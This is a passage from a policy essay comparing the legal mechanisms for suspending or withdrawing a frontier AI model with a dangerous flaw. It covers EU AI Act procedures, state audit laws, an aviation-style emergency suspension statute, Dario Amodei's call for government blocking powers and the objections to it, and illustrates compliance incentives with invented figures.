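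In Europe, the Commission and its AI Office would make the decision. The company might not have to report the flaw, because the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has already caused harm. The AI Office could still learn about the flaw from the press, or from a panel of independent scientists who can send it a formal alert. It could then ask for documents, test the model and negotiate. If the company promised a fix, the Commission could make that promise binding. If it didn't, the Commission could ask it to withdraw the model, and fine it if it refused. This is also a threat, but European legislators have defined the demand and the penalty in advance.

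The company would normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decided, so a withdrawal would probably take several weeks, though the Commission can shorten the response period in an emergency. Its order would cover only the EU market and could last until the company complied. The company would have two months to challenge the order in the EU's General Court, but would have to obey in the meantime unless a judge suspended it.

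A state audit law would do the least about this model. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety plan. If the plan called for two weeks of attacks on the safeguards and the staff had spent two days, the auditor should notice. The attorney general could then ask a court for a penalty, and the company could defend itself and appeal. This might take a year or more, while the model stayed on sale. If the company had followed a weak plan, it might not have broken the law. But the auditor would see records that the Commerce Department might never get, and the next model's safeguards might be better as a result.

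### What an emergency suspension could look like

Aviation law is a model for a faster system that still gives the company a hearing. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft with the same type of panel. The agency said which aircraft the order covered, what was wrong, and that each could fly again after passing an approved inspection. On 24 January it approved the inspection method, and airlines started returning the aircraft to service within days.

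That took 18 days, as long as the June controls on Anthropic lasted, but the airlines knew from the start what the problem was. The order also applied to United Airlines, which was not involved in the accident, because its aircraft had the same part.

The FAA can issue an emergency order without notice, but must immediately begin a proceeding on the emergency. If it suspends an operating certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days. In most circumstances, either side can then take the case to a federal appeals court.

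Congress could adapt this for AI. In the example, federal testers would reproduce the attack on Friday morning and compare the model with tools that attackers already have. If the model made a dangerous attack substantially easier, the head of the agency could suspend it that afternoon for users of any nationality. She would have to give the company the test results, in private if publishing them would help attackers. An independent board would review the emergency within five days, and the suspension would end after 14 days unless the board extended it. The company could restore the model once the testers had failed to make the attack or its obvious variants work on the repaired version.

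The order would have to cover any other model with the same flaw and similar capability. Under this rule, officials in June would have had to suspend the weaker models that Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities, or explain to the board why Fable 5 was different.

| | Single-company letter | EU procedure | State audit law | Emergency suspension statute (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
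| Speed | Hours | Usually weeks or months | Months or years | Hours or days |
| Reach | Foreign users, and sometimes everyone in practice | Models on the EU market | The developer's safety practices | All users in the United States |
| Predictability | Low | Fairly high, though the powers are new | High for companies that follow their plans | High if Congress defines the danger clearly |
| Equal treatment | Officials choose the company | Same duties above the threshold, but the Commission picks its cases | Same duties for all large developers | One order for every model with the same flaw |
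| Review | Narrow | Hearing first, then a full court challenge | Court decides before any penalty | Independent board within days, then a court |
| Durability | Until officials change their minds | Until the EU amends the act | Until the state repeals it or Congress overrides it | The order expires but the power remains |
| Information gained | What officials already have, plus what the company offers in talks | Documents and the Commission's own tests | Regular access to records and staff | Tests of the disputed model |

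The comparison with aircraft has limits. An inspector can check whether four bolts are in place, but nobody can check every prompt that might get past a model's safeguards. Reddie warns that a system that demands perfect technical control may be incompatible with useful frontier models. A good statute would therefore reserve emergency action for known flaws that add serious danger, rather than applying it to every jailbreak. Regulators also could not withdraw a model from use once its weights were public, as they can with an aircraft.

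### Amodei's proposal and the objections

Two days before Anthropic received the June letter, its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for the government to have formal power to block models. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could, in his words, "block or deter deployment" (Miami Herald, *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). He compared this to stopping unsafe aircraft from taking off (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’*, 2026).

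Anthropic's plan would also let the government reverse a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, included an outside evaluator who could not block a model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Amodei's ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

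Anthropic had asked for the government to have this power, but Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June letter came without published standards, so Anthropic's complaint when the government took its model offline was not necessarily hypocritical. Rozenshtein similarly concluded from the letter that if Washington wanted to switch frontier models on and off as national-security assets, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. He didn't say what those standards should be, which is the hardest part of writing such a law.

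Cost is the easiest objection to answer. If the law covered only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, even tests and audits costing $30 million a year would take at most 6% of a covered company's revenue.

Delay is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and each one waits 60 days for approval. Customers would have the newest model for only 30 days before its successor was ready for review. Defenders would also wait longer for tools that find flaws in their software. Testers could reduce the delay by starting before training ends, and Congress could let a developer release its model if the testers missed a deadline. That would push the testers to finish, but an understaffed agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through by default. The testing centre's present budget would be far too small for this job.

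Critics also worry that the large developers would control the rules or the people who enforce them. Axios expected Amodei's plan to bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Aviation shows that this concern is reasonable. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the rest on 13 March 2019, two days after China did. An AI auditor whom the developer chooses and pays would have similar reasons to be lenient. The government could assign auditors at random and charge the developer for the audit, so that auditors would not need to please developers to get work.

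Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. Congress can make foreign companies follow the same rules when they sell to Americans, as the EU does with American developers in Europe, but it cannot stop people from downloading a Chinese model whose weights are already on the internet. If that model is as capable as the American one under review, blocking the American model does little for security and sends customers to the Chinese one. This is a good reason to require officials to show that a model adds to the danger, but a much weaker reason to let a company release a model that helps attackers do something no other tool can.

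### How a statute changes a threat

A statute can make a threat more credible even if the punishment is smaller. The developer in the earlier example refused to do $50 million of safety work under a vague threat of a $1 billion sanction because refusing added only $40 million to its expected loss.

Now suppose Congress creates a suspension power, and a suspension would cost the developer $300 million. The law says clearly what the developer must do, so a company that complies faces only a 5% chance of suspension. The agency has clear authority and a penalty it is willing to use, so a company that refuses faces a 60% chance. Refusing now adds

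(0.60 − 0.05) × $300 million = $165 million,

and the developer does the work. These figures are invented, but they show that a sanction less than a third as large can give a company about four times as much reason to comply. Much of the improvement comes from protecting companies that obey.

As an alternative to legislative threats, Halfteck proposed that Congress pass laws now that would take effect later if stated conditions were met, and expire after a set time. This would also make the threats more believable. For instance, Congress could enact a suspension power in 2027 that takes effect in July 2028 only if an independent review finds that developers have not carried out the audits they promised in the White House Accord. Companies would know how to avoid the suspension power and would not have to guess whether Congress would vote for it. Since 1813, the Supreme Court has accepted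 laws that depend on a later finding of fact. The weakness is that companies would lobby hard to influence whoever makes the finding.

A statute limits officials only if they can't use other powers to get around it. If Congress created an emergency suspension procedure but left export law unchanged, officials could still avoid the independent board by sending an "is informed" letter. Congress could allow these letters only in cases involving a particular foreign buyer or intelligence service, and require officials to use the suspension procedure when they want a model withdrawn from general sale.

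No law would stop officials from making informal requests to companies. Congress could require them to record any request to delay or withdraw a model, and to send the record to an oversight committee within a week, in secret if necessary. The company would then have some evidence if the request turned into a threat, and Congress would learn how often officials persuade companies to comply without using any legal power.
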